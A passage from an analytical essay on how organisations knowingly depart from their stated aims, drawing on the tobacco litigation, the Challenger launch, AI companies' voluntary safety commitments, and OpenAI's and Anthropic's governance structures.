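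If most of the seven founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes, so a disagreement among the founders could let the investors decide. The share lapses once fewer than three of the founders have remained in their holding company for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer would need more than one election to replace most of the directors.

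#### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust is the only one of these defences that could correct the founders. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic's success, and its single Class T share lets it vote for directors but gives it no right to profits. Eldar and Ørberg argue that OpenAI's nonprofit parent, by contrast, benefits when the company makes money. Trustees who do not gain from a release are better placed to notice when an argument that began with safety has shifted to sales. The trustees can remove some directors if they find that directors are knowingly breaking the charter.

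How many directors they can remove matters. Anthropic's filings describe the trust's directors as a majority of the board. But by Ortutay's account, the trust alone elects only three of the seven, and other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal. Ortutay reports that the founders are likely to control that committee. Anthropic has put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on it.

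The trust had more power before the share sale. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post (loops, 2026), says that the trust elected four of the seven directors under the earlier charter, although one of those seats was vacant. The trust can no longer replace a majority of the board without the founders' cooperation. Anthropic disclosed the new arrangement before the public bought any shares, so this is not a hidden departure from its commitments. Still, a reader who saw only the word "majority" on the cover of the filing would probably overestimate the trust's power.

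The trustees also need to know what to look for. In October the four were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with a fifth seat empty. They seem likely to be independent, but Mowshowitz thought they looked more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. If they cannot say which test result should stop a release, the trust will not protect Anthropic from ignorance of its ends. They could hire experts, but would still have to decide when to overrule the company's experts.

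The Class T share has no expiry date, but others can change the trust's powers. Eldar and Ørberg wrote in April that large enough majorities of stockholders could amend the trust, a provision they took to be for extreme circumstances. Mowshowitz reads the October filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have their own class of share, which votes only on certain limited matters. As of early October, Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, so outsiders could not check exactly what the trustees had promised or how others might remove their powers. The old charter required Anthropic to notify the trust before some major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Such notice gives the trustees a chance to act before any damage is done.

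#### Suppliers, customers and staff

These measures protect against owners, but an organisation can depend just as much on customers who have no stake in it, such as the American government. When Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon in early 2026 over limits on the military use of its models, it risked losing revenue and influence. Eldar and Ørberg see its conduct as a sign that its mission-centred structure works. That conduct may equally reflect the views of the founders, who would probably have made the same choice in an ordinary company they controlled. The dispute does show that Anthropic was willing to refuse a powerful customer, at a time when it had many others.

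Employees can be harder to refuse. OpenAI's board had full legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. He returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left. If Anthropic's trustees ever try to remove its directors, their decision will hold only if enough engineers stay and the cloud companies keep supplying computing power.

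## Knowing deviation and how it is hidden

Trustees, shareholders and courts can defend a stated end only if they find out that managers are departing from it, so managers who do this knowingly have good reason to hide it. Some organisations have hidden it for decades. This takes less lying than one might expect, because most employees can do their jobs honestly without comparing what the organisation promises with what it does.

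### Policies kept for show

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that schools, hospitals and government offices survive largely by looking the way people expect. Because their results are hard to measure, the public judges a school by its certified teachers and recognised subjects, and a hospital by its licensed doctors and accepted treatments. These expectations are general but the work varies from case to case, so an official curriculum may not suit the pupils in a particular classroom.

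A school in this position could reject the curriculum or admit that it is mostly for show, but it would lose support either way. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations more often resort to decoupling, which means keeping a policy or structure for show while doing the work without regard to it. Managers leave the work to professionals and inspect it only ceremonially, because closer inspection "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". They also keep goals vague and avoid collecting data on results, so a hospital reports how many patients it treated rather than how many it cured.

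Such an organisation keeps running because everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith and politely overlooks signs to the contrary. Decoupling can therefore happen without any knowing deviation. A teacher who ignores the curriculum because it confuses her pupils is serving the school's purpose, and a head teacher who trusts her may not know that she ignores it. Decoupling becomes knowing deviation when the people in charge see that the work no longer serves the stated end and keep the policy in place to hide this from others.

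Decoupling is easier to measure in companies that promise to spend money. In *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, Westphal and Zajac followed large American corporations that adopted share buyback programmes in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when investors wanted proof that boards were controlling their executives. Some corporations bought the shares, while others did little to carry out their programmes. Decoupling was more common where chief executives had more power over their boards, and where the company had already seen, through its own experience or its connections, that this was possible. The pattern looks more like calculation than forgetfulness, though a company can also announce a buyback sincerely and then find a better use for the money.

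### Policies that staff follow to no purpose

In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished policy–practice decoupling, in which an organisation ignores its policy, from means–ends decoupling, in which it carries out a policy that does little for its purpose. They argued that the second had become more common and consequential, and that researchers had wrongly concentrated on the first. Growing demands for accountability press organisations to do what their policies say, even when nobody can tell whether the policies work. The organisations then add monitoring staff, reform themselves continually and divert resources from their core goals.

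Both gaps could appear in the laboratory whose questions about biological weapons have become so easy that they no longer identify a dangerous model. Testers who skip the questions are ignoring the policy, while those who ask every question and carefully record the answers are following it without learning whether the model is dangerous. An auditor with a checklist would catch only the testers who skipped. Stricter audits might make things worse, since testers who must follow an approved list have less freedom to write harder questions.

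Most people who follow a useless policy do not know that it is useless, but managers who do know can hide behind it. If they learn that a test cannot detect the danger, they can still truthfully announce that every model has passed.

### Choosing not to find out

Managers can also avoid learning things that would oblige them to act. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang, each player either took $6 and left a stranger $1, or took $5 and left the stranger $5. When players could see both payments, about three-quarters chose the equal split. In another version, players saw only their own payment and had to click a button, at no cost, to learn whether the $6 option would hurt the stranger or help. Nearly half did not click. Among players for whom the $6 option really did hurt the stranger, fewer than 40 percent chose the equal split. Many of the players clearly preferred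 not to know, but these were small sums in a laboratory, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often managers do the same.

American courts call this wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind only if he believed that a fact very probably existed and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A chief executive who suspects that a safety test is going badly, and asks the head of testing to postpone her report until after the release, probably meets this standard. A director who has never thought about the test does not, although he may be negligent.

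Wilful ignorance counts as knowing deviation because the person knows enough to see why a study's findings would be unwelcome. It is hard to prove because a study nobody carried out has no results. The decision to avoid the study may still leave evidence, such as a cancelled budget or an instruction to send all findings through the lawyers.

### The cigarette companies' promise

In December 1953, as new research linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the leading American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed on a joint response. On 4 January 1954 they published a full-page newspaper advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in which they accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". According to *The Alleged Racketeering Acts*, a list the US government later filed in court,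 they promised to safeguard smokers' health, support disinterested research and reveal its results to the public.

Whether the companies meant to put health first depends on what they knew. They knew a good deal in 1954, though less than they did later. Claude Teague, a chemist at Reynolds, had reviewed the published studies in 1953 and concluded that they tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. But scientists had not yet reached a consensus in 1954, so the companies' claim that nobody had proved the link was defensible. The claim became much harder to defend in 1964, when the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, but the companies went on calling the link an open question for decades.

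The tobacco companies' internal documents contradict their public statements, and the D.C. Circuit recounted much of this evidence in *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009). In 1971 Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, denied on television that smoking endangered pregnant women or their babies, although his head of research had given him contrary information two years earlier. In 1977 a company lawyer warned Cullman that a jointly funded research project had found that cigarette smoke causes emphysema. The public relations chief of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote to its president that a court might find "that we are making false or misleading statements". William Farone, who worked at Philip Morris for 18 years, testified that he had never spoken to a scientist there who said smoking didn't cause disease.

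The tobacco companies gave grants to many university scientists through a committee they set up in 1954, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. But the committee also ran "special projects" to produce favourable findings and expert witnesses for lawsuits. The companies worried that their own studies of secondhand smoke might produce unfavourable results, so they created a separate centre to fund the work and make it appear independent.

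The US government sued the cigarette companies in 1999 under a racketeering law. After a nine-month trial with almost 14,000 exhibits, Judge Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, ruled that the companies had conspired to defraud smokers by falsely denying that smoking causes disease and that nicotine is addictive, falsely marketing "light" cigarettes as less harmful, and suppressing research. She found other accusations unproven, including the claim that the companies had deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes. The appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009.

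The companies replied, as Joint Defendants (2005), that their pledges were not false when made and that the research council had fulfilled them. They added that cigarette packets had carried health warnings for nearly 40 years and that they all now admitted smoking causes disease. They may be partly right that the pledges were not false when made. Some executives may have hoped in 1954 that research would clear cigarettes, in which case they only later began to deviate knowingly. The claim that the pledges were fulfilled is much weaker. Anyone could see that the companies spent the money, but they did not tell the public what they had learned.

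On appeal, the companies also objected that Kessler had combined the knowledge of many employees and attributed it to the company as a whole. The appeals judges shared this doubt about "collective intent" and looked instead at the people who had made, ordered or approved each statement. But they did not require proof that a particular executive had received a particular memo. If a company's research repeatedly supports a conclusion, its employees accept that conclusion in internal memos, and its chief executive then denies it in public, a court may infer that he knew. Reckless disregard for the truth is also enough. This standard is a good compromise for investigators between counting everything that any employee knows and counting only what the board admits to knowing.

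The deception lasted so long because the companies had agreed in 1953 that none of them would advertise its cigarettes as less risky than the others', so none had much to gain from speaking frankly. Their slogan was also hard to refute, because some question about a disease is always open. Liggett, the smallest of the manufacturers in the case, eventually broke with the others by admitting that smoking causes cancer and is addictive and by cooperating with the authorities, and Kessler imposed no remedies on it.

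### The Challenger launch

The tobacco case is clear because the same executives often knew one thing and announced another. The loss of the shuttle Challenger is much harder to classify. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, past rubber rings that sealed poorly in the cold. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the company.

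The night before Challenger's launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F, the coldest temperature for the seals on any earlier flight. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier that a failed seal could kill a crew. Managers at NASA's Marshall center objected, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion, during which a senior executive told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers approved the launch over the engineers' objections. The NASA officials who made the final launch decision never heard about the argument.

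NASA professed to put safety first, so this looks like a knowing gamble. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, and against its own engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Lund testified that he normally had to prove a launch was safe, but this time had felt obliged to prove it was unsafe. Evidence of the danger was also available. The commission counted damaged seals on all four earlier flights launched below 65°F, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared the earlier decisions to Russian roulette, because managers had taken each safe landing as a reason to worry less about the next flight.

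The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent nearly a decade on the case and came to a different conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, though she had expected to find them breaking rules to keep to the schedule. The original design allowed for no damage to the rings. When engineers found the first erosion in 1981, they studied it, calculated that the joint still had a margin of safety and accepted it. They found worse damage in 1984 and 1985, and in one case gas got past a first ring and eroded the backup behind it. Each time they analysed the damage and accepted a little more. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. By 1986, Thiokol and NASA treated damaged seals as a familiar problem with a known margin.

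In her account, the managers on the telephone thought they were rejecting a weak argument. Thiokol's charts left out the flights without damage, and including them would have made the effect of cold obvious. One of the flights with damage had launched at 75°F. The engineers who now objected had also recommended flying after earlier damage.

Vaughan's explanation is more convincing for the years before the launch than for the night before it. A manager who thought an explosion likely had far more to lose from launching than from waiting for warmer weather, which is evidence that the managers were not simply gambling. But Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation within about half an hour rather than gradually, without new data and after excluding the engineers from the decision. If Lund still believed his engineers and voted to please NASA, he deviated knowingly, whatever the others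 believed. Marshall's managers said they had not reported the dispute to their superiors because they considered it settled at their level. They may have been sincere, but their silence kept the warning from the people who most needed it.

The case shows that whether people deviate knowingly or by mistake depends on what they take the stated end to mean. NASA's managers could sincerely say that they put safety first because, over five years, they had come to call more and more damage safe. An investigator should therefore ask whether people thought they were meeting the standard, and also find its earliest written version and read the reasons for each change. Some changes may be sound, if new tests showed that the old limit was too strict. But relaxing a limit only because nothing has gone wrong yet is a bad sign, whether a space agency does it or an AI laboratory does it after each release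 without an accident.

An error of this kind is harder to excuse once somebody has explained it. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to damage from falling insulating foam, which managers had also come to accept over many flights. Vaughan's book had been available to them for seven years, though they may still have failed to recognise the pattern in their own work.

### AI developers' voluntary commitments

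AI developers have made many promises that nobody can enforce. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked eight commitments on safety, security and public trust that fifteen companies accepted in 2023 and Apple accepted in July 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. A company earned a point for an indicator if it had published enough evidence that it met it. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6 percent of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

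The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. The averages for the eight commitments varied just as much:

| Commitment | Average score | What affects the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and got the points anyway |
| Public reporting | 64% | Every company reported its models' capabilities, which is also good marketing |
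| Research on risks to society | 55% | The wording is very vague, for example "protecting children" |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | Every company got one of the four points for joining the same consortium |
| Testing models by attacking them | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the listed risks |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
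| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 17% or 23% | Companies have reasons to keep security measures secret |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Wang and colleagues give two averages for this commitment because in one place they count Palantir as meeting none of the commitment's three indicators, and in another they count it as meeting all three.

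A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The companies had promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting, so some may have kept their other promises in private. A point can also mislead. Meta earned one for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Companies that scored well may not have changed anything. The seven that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group scored higher because the commitments were closer to what it was already doing.

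AI companies later made more exact promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, to define in advance which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. By November 2025, eight of the 20 companies that had signed had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories.

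The 12 published frameworks are mostly weak. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored them in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a company could score badly and behave well, or the reverse. The standard is demanding for such a young field, and it comes from earlier work by SaferAI, the nonprofit where the evaluators worked. But a company that copied the best practices already in its rivals' frameworks would score 54 percent, so the scores are not low just because the test is too hard.

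The most useful finding is that many of the frameworks rule out very little. Most companies say they "may consider" a drastic step such as pausing development, but leave unclear who would decide. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Several measure the danger of their own models relative to competitors' models, so if one company lowers its standards, the others can follow without breaking their frameworks. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, who might have noticed a decoupled policy before outsiders did.

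### Why a broken promise does not reveal its cause

The eight companies without frameworks may have had different reasons for not publishing one. One of the Chinese signatories, 01.AI, reportedly stopped training very large models in early 2025, so it may have thought it had little left to regulate. Another company may not have known what to put in a framework, which would be ignorance of ends. This is easy to believe because none of the companies that did publish one could clearly define an acceptable risk. Managers at other companies may have thought their existing policies served the same purpose, or decided that a framework would only give critics something to quote.

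Research on other industries supports this caution. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local managers responded without central coordination, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes an unplanned result of their actions.

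Companies may also disagree with their critics about what they promised. Meta counted publishing information about its models as fulfilling the commitment to share information on risks, while Wang and colleagues gave points only for sharing beyond what was already public. Meta's reading favored the company, but the commitment was loose enough that someone could sincerely read it that way.

Even the officials who ask for a promise may not expect much from it. Ramoglu, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, argue that policymakers often promote a practice while silently expecting organisations to treat it as a ritual. The White House created no way to check whether companies kept their commitments, which fits this account, though the White House may simply have wanted quick agreement in a new field. If neither the White House nor the companies took the promises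 very seriously, the promises misled members of the public who did.

To tell these explanations apart, outsiders need to know what managers believed when they let the promise lapse. A company that openly withdraws a commitment at least gives reasons that others can dispute. If it stays silent, the best evidence is in its private files. In the tobacco case, it took decades of lawsuits to bring those files out, though court cases have already made some of OpenAI's internal documents public. An easier test is to remind the company of its promise and wait, since managers who merely overlooked a framework can publish one within a few months.

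A California law, SB 53, may produce more evidence. It requires large developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. Enforcement could force companies to explain what their managers knew. But the law also gives companies a reason to write "may consider" more often, because a framework that leaves every difficult decision open is hard to violate.

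## OpenAI's change from nonprofit to company, 2015 to 2026

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some of the company's private files public. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, launched a competitor, xAI, in 2023, and sued in August 2024, claiming that his former partners had turned a charity into a business for their own gain. His lawyers obtained emails, notes of calls and a journal kept by Greg Brockman, another co-founder. They quoted the passages that looked like deceit, and OpenAI responded with longer extracts. Both sides chose what to quote, but no other AI developer has left such good public evidence of what its leaders knew when they changed course.

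### The founding promises

Musk, Brockman, Sam Altman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI because they wanted "someone other than Google" to develop AGI, according to *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw), a January 2026 ruling in which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out the undisputed facts. They agreed that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and that a foundation would own the technology. They stated in the certificate of incorporation that OpenAI would not exist for anyone's private gain and would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable".

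The words "when applicable" let the board keep almost anything closed. The ban on private gain was firmer, but it bound only the nonprofit, not any company it might later own. In April 2020 OpenAI amended the certificate to replace the aim of open-sourcing its technology with an aim to "distribute" it.

OpenAI announced at its founding that donors had committed $1 billion. OpenAI (2025) told the court that it received about $133.2 million in donations between 2016 and 2020. Musk gave about $38 million, and a third of that went to rent.

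### The 2017 talks and Brockman's journal

By 2017 the founders thought that AGI would cost more than donors would give. They discussed adding a for-profit affiliate, becoming a public benefit corporation (which they called a "B-corp"), and attaching OpenAI to Tesla, Musk's car company.

Musk's lawyers told the court that he had insisted on OpenAI remaining essentially a philanthropic endeavour. They took those words from notes of a September 2017 call, which OpenAI printed in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). In the notes, Musk asks how to turn the nonprofit into an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" in the form of a B-corp or an ordinary company. He wanted the nonprofit to survive "in some form". By OpenAI's account, he created a public benefit corporation for the purpose soon afterwards, and the talks failed because he demanded majority ownership and full control.

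On 20 September Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others either left or committed to the nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk.

Brockman was less settled in private. That month he wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics", and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 6 November, after breakfast with Sutskever, he concluded that "we truly want the b-corp". He wrote that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He admitted that they wanted Musk out, and expected that if they later formed a for-profit company without Musk, "his story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him".

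After meeting Musk, Brockman added that it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit from him" and "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert it without him. A few days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff took the January ruling as confirming that there was substantial evidence that OpenAI's leaders had given "knowingly false assurances". OpenAI reads the journal as showing a refusal to lie. Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" by giving him two more board seats, staying for a fixed period and promising not to recruit colleagues if they left. They never accepted, because they feared being trapped in a nonprofit that could not raise enough money while Musk built a competitor at Tesla. OpenAI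 maintains that Musk and his staff knew the two men preferred a B-corp, and that nobody lied to him.

OpenAI's reading of the sentence about a lie is better. Brockman was working out what he could not honestly promise, and in his next line he wrote what he could tell Musk instead, that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. According to Brockman's notes, they then told Musk that they wanted to get more results in the nonprofit and raise money there, which was true but incomplete.

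The rest of the journal is harder to explain away. OpenAI complains in its post that context is missing, but the post omits the entries about reaching $1 billion and "making the billions". In January 2018 Brockman was still telling Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit. He may have meant it, since OpenAI was raising donations at the time, but a donor who heard this would probably not have guessed that he preferred something else. OpenAI was still a nonprofit, so he had not yet broken any commitment to remain one. The records show that he was less than frank with Musk, a major donor, but they don't prove that he deceived him.

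Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive", but she did not decide that he had. A judge asked to end a case before trial must read the evidence in the way most favourable to the other side, here Musk. Her explanation left out Brockman's condition about what might happen three months later, though she had quoted it in full earlier in the ruling. She left a jury to decide whether Musk had relied on the assurances, and whether he had given his money on the condition that OpenAI stay open-source and nonprofit. In an earlier order, reported in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she had called the existence of any charitable trust "a toss-up".

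### The capped-profit company of 2019

Musk resigned from the board in February 2018. A few weeks later, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about the plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Altman sent Musk draft terms for the venture in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019.

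On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit subsidiary whose investors and employees could earn a limited return. OpenAI promised to put the mission ahead of that return. A company witness later put the overall limit at more than $250 billion. The nonprofit would get only what was left after investors and employees had received that amount. The nonprofit moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company.

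Microsoft's investments, as FindLaw's text of the ruling records them, show how the limits worked in practice:

| Date | Microsoft invested | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first | 6 |

Lower multiples made sense as the investment became less risky. But under the 2023 agreement the limit was to rise by 20 percent a year from January 2025, which would double it about every four years. Few investors earn 20 percent a year for long, so the limit would eventually have restrained very little.

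In its tax returns, OpenAI committed to stay free of any need to earn a financial return, and this is the clearest commitment against which to test the new company. Altman and his colleagues could say what would break it, and they knew the company did not match it, because they had designed the company to attract investors who wanted returns. Even so, the move to a for-profit subsidiary was an announced revision rather than a knowing deviation, because OpenAI announced it and gave its reasons, and its board had the authority to make it.

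The announcement did not cover everything. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the limit on profits, or told him that nearly all the nonprofit's assets had left it. OpenAI also kept the old financial clause in its tax returns for years afterwards. That looks more like carelessness than deceit, since news outlets reported Microsoft's investment.

OpenAI's main defence is that its mission needed more capital than donations could supply. The figures support this. In five years, donors gave about 13 percent of the $1 billion promised. According to Brockman's notes, Musk complained in November 2017 that he was providing 70 percent of the cash, and predicted that donors would "run to the hills" when asked for $10 billion. OpenAI also says that when Musk left, he gave it no chance of success without billions of dollars and encouraged it to find its own way to raise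 the money.

The purpose in OpenAI's 2015 certificate was to fund research, development and distribution of AI technology, and a charity can do a great deal of that with $133 million. OpenAI needed billions only if it had to build AGI itself. Its founders seem to have wanted to do so from the start, since they worried that Google would build it first. So OpenAI was sincere in arguing that it needed more capital, and probably right about the costs, but its argument justifies a more ambitious mission than the one it had filed with the state.

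It is harder to tell whether money later became the goal. Brockman thought about the mission and his own fortune in the same weeks, as many founders do. He told the court that his stake was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). But he could have become that rich from a decision he made mainly for the mission. A choice between the business and the mission would be better evidence, and OpenAI faced one over its computing power.

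### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised to dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had "so far". Suppose OpenAI had 100 units in 2023 and doubled its supply every year. After four years it would have 1,600 units, and the promised 20 would be 1.25 percent of the total. The promise was still unusually exact, and anyone with access to the company's allocation records could have checked it. OpenAI published neither its total computing power nor the team's share, so outsiders had no way to check.

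Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to the 20 percent and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Altman publicly agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it. That summer the company told a group of US senators that it had always meant the 20 percent to cover safety work across the company, not one team.

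This reply does not fit the original announcement well, since OpenAI had promised the computing power for aligning superintelligent systems. A promise that covers all safety work is much easier to keep, because it includes work that a company selling chatbots would have to do anyway, such as stopping them from giving dangerous advice.

This decision comes closest to knowing deviation of any that OpenAI made. OpenAI had promised a specific amount, so its managers could tell what would count as breaking the promise. If Fortune's sources were right, the allocation did not match that amount. The people who refused the requests had the numbers and almost certainly knew about the promise, because the company had advertised it. OpenAI never announced that it was withdrawing the promise, and reinterpreted it only after its researchers had complained.

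One reason for caution is that the evidence comes from former employees and unnamed sources, whereas the evidence about 2017 comes from documents written at the time. Another is that the team lasted ten months of a planned four years, so managers may have expected to make up the shortfall later. They may also have believed that better products served the mission. In that case they knowingly fell short of the specific promise, but their failure with respect to the mission was that they pursued a wrong end. OpenAI could resolve most of these questions by publishing the allocation records.

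### The board dismisses Altman

When the nonprofit's board briefly dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, it gave little explanation beyond saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

Testimony in the Musk case revealed more about the directors' reasons. Sutskever, one of the directors, testified in 2025 that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Much of his material came from another executive, Mira Murati. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who lost their board seats when Altman returned, also testified at the trial. Toner had said in 2024 that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

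According to OpenAI's summary in March 2024, a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the company instead attributed it to a breakdown of trust. The firm found that the directors had not acted out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its research, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because a board that cannot rely on what its chief executive tells it about safety may dismiss him for lack of candour without believing that any particular product is dangerous. If Toner is right, the directors lacked the facts to apply even a perfectly clear mission. The public evidence does not show whether Altman misled them on purpose, or whether they dismissed him to defend the mission or only because they had fallen out with him.

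### The restructuring of October 2025

In February 2022 Altman shared with Microsoft a plan to restructure OpenAI as it became "a more commercial effort". One objective was to remove the nonprofit from formal control. The stated reason was to reduce "private benefit risk", presumably the risk of breaking the American rule that a charity must not serve private interests.

A proposal to end the nonprofit's control of OpenAI became public in 2024. That October, Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, opened a review. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that she was involved because the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware charity, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company,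 it agreed in 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control.

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation held about 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. OpenAI valued the foundation's stake at about $130 billion in January 2026. The foundation planned to give $25 billion towards health and AI safety, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). As part of the restructuring, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (Fortune, 2025).

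The two attorneys general did not object, on conditions. Jennings published hers in a press release, and Bonta's are in a signed agreement, California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The most important are these:

| Condition | Its limit |
|---|---|
| The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them | This lasts only while the foundation holds a special class of stock, which its board may give up |
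| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission | The mission does not define safety |
| The foundation's safety committee can halt a release, even of a model that passes the company's own risk thresholds | Only the committee's chair must stay off the company's board |
| Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must not sit on the company's board | All the others may sit on both |
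| The company reports publicly every year on its progress towards the mission | Nobody has agreed on how to measure that progress |
| The foundation gives California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or control | Notice gives the attorney general time to act, but no veto |

These conditions are much more specific than the mission. The attorneys general can go to court to enforce them, and California's agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. The company also needs the foundation's approval to change its mission.

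Critics doubt that the foundation will use its powers. One of them, Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory", since nothing showed that the nonprofit had ever made the business follow its values. This overlooks the dismissal of Altman, when the nonprofit's board tried to exert control over the business. But the attempt failed, and directors who remember it may be slow to try again. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the restructuring, published five signs for judging whether OpenAI was taking the new structure seriously over the following year.

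Under the four questions, the restructuring is the clearest announced revision in OpenAI's history. The leaders knew they were replacing the 2019 structure, said so in advance, argued for the change, and changed the plan when the officials who represent the public objected. The conditions also supply some of what the mission lacks, since the directors can now identify certain actions as failures, such as ignoring the safety committee. The early donors had no vote, but they had none under the old structure either.

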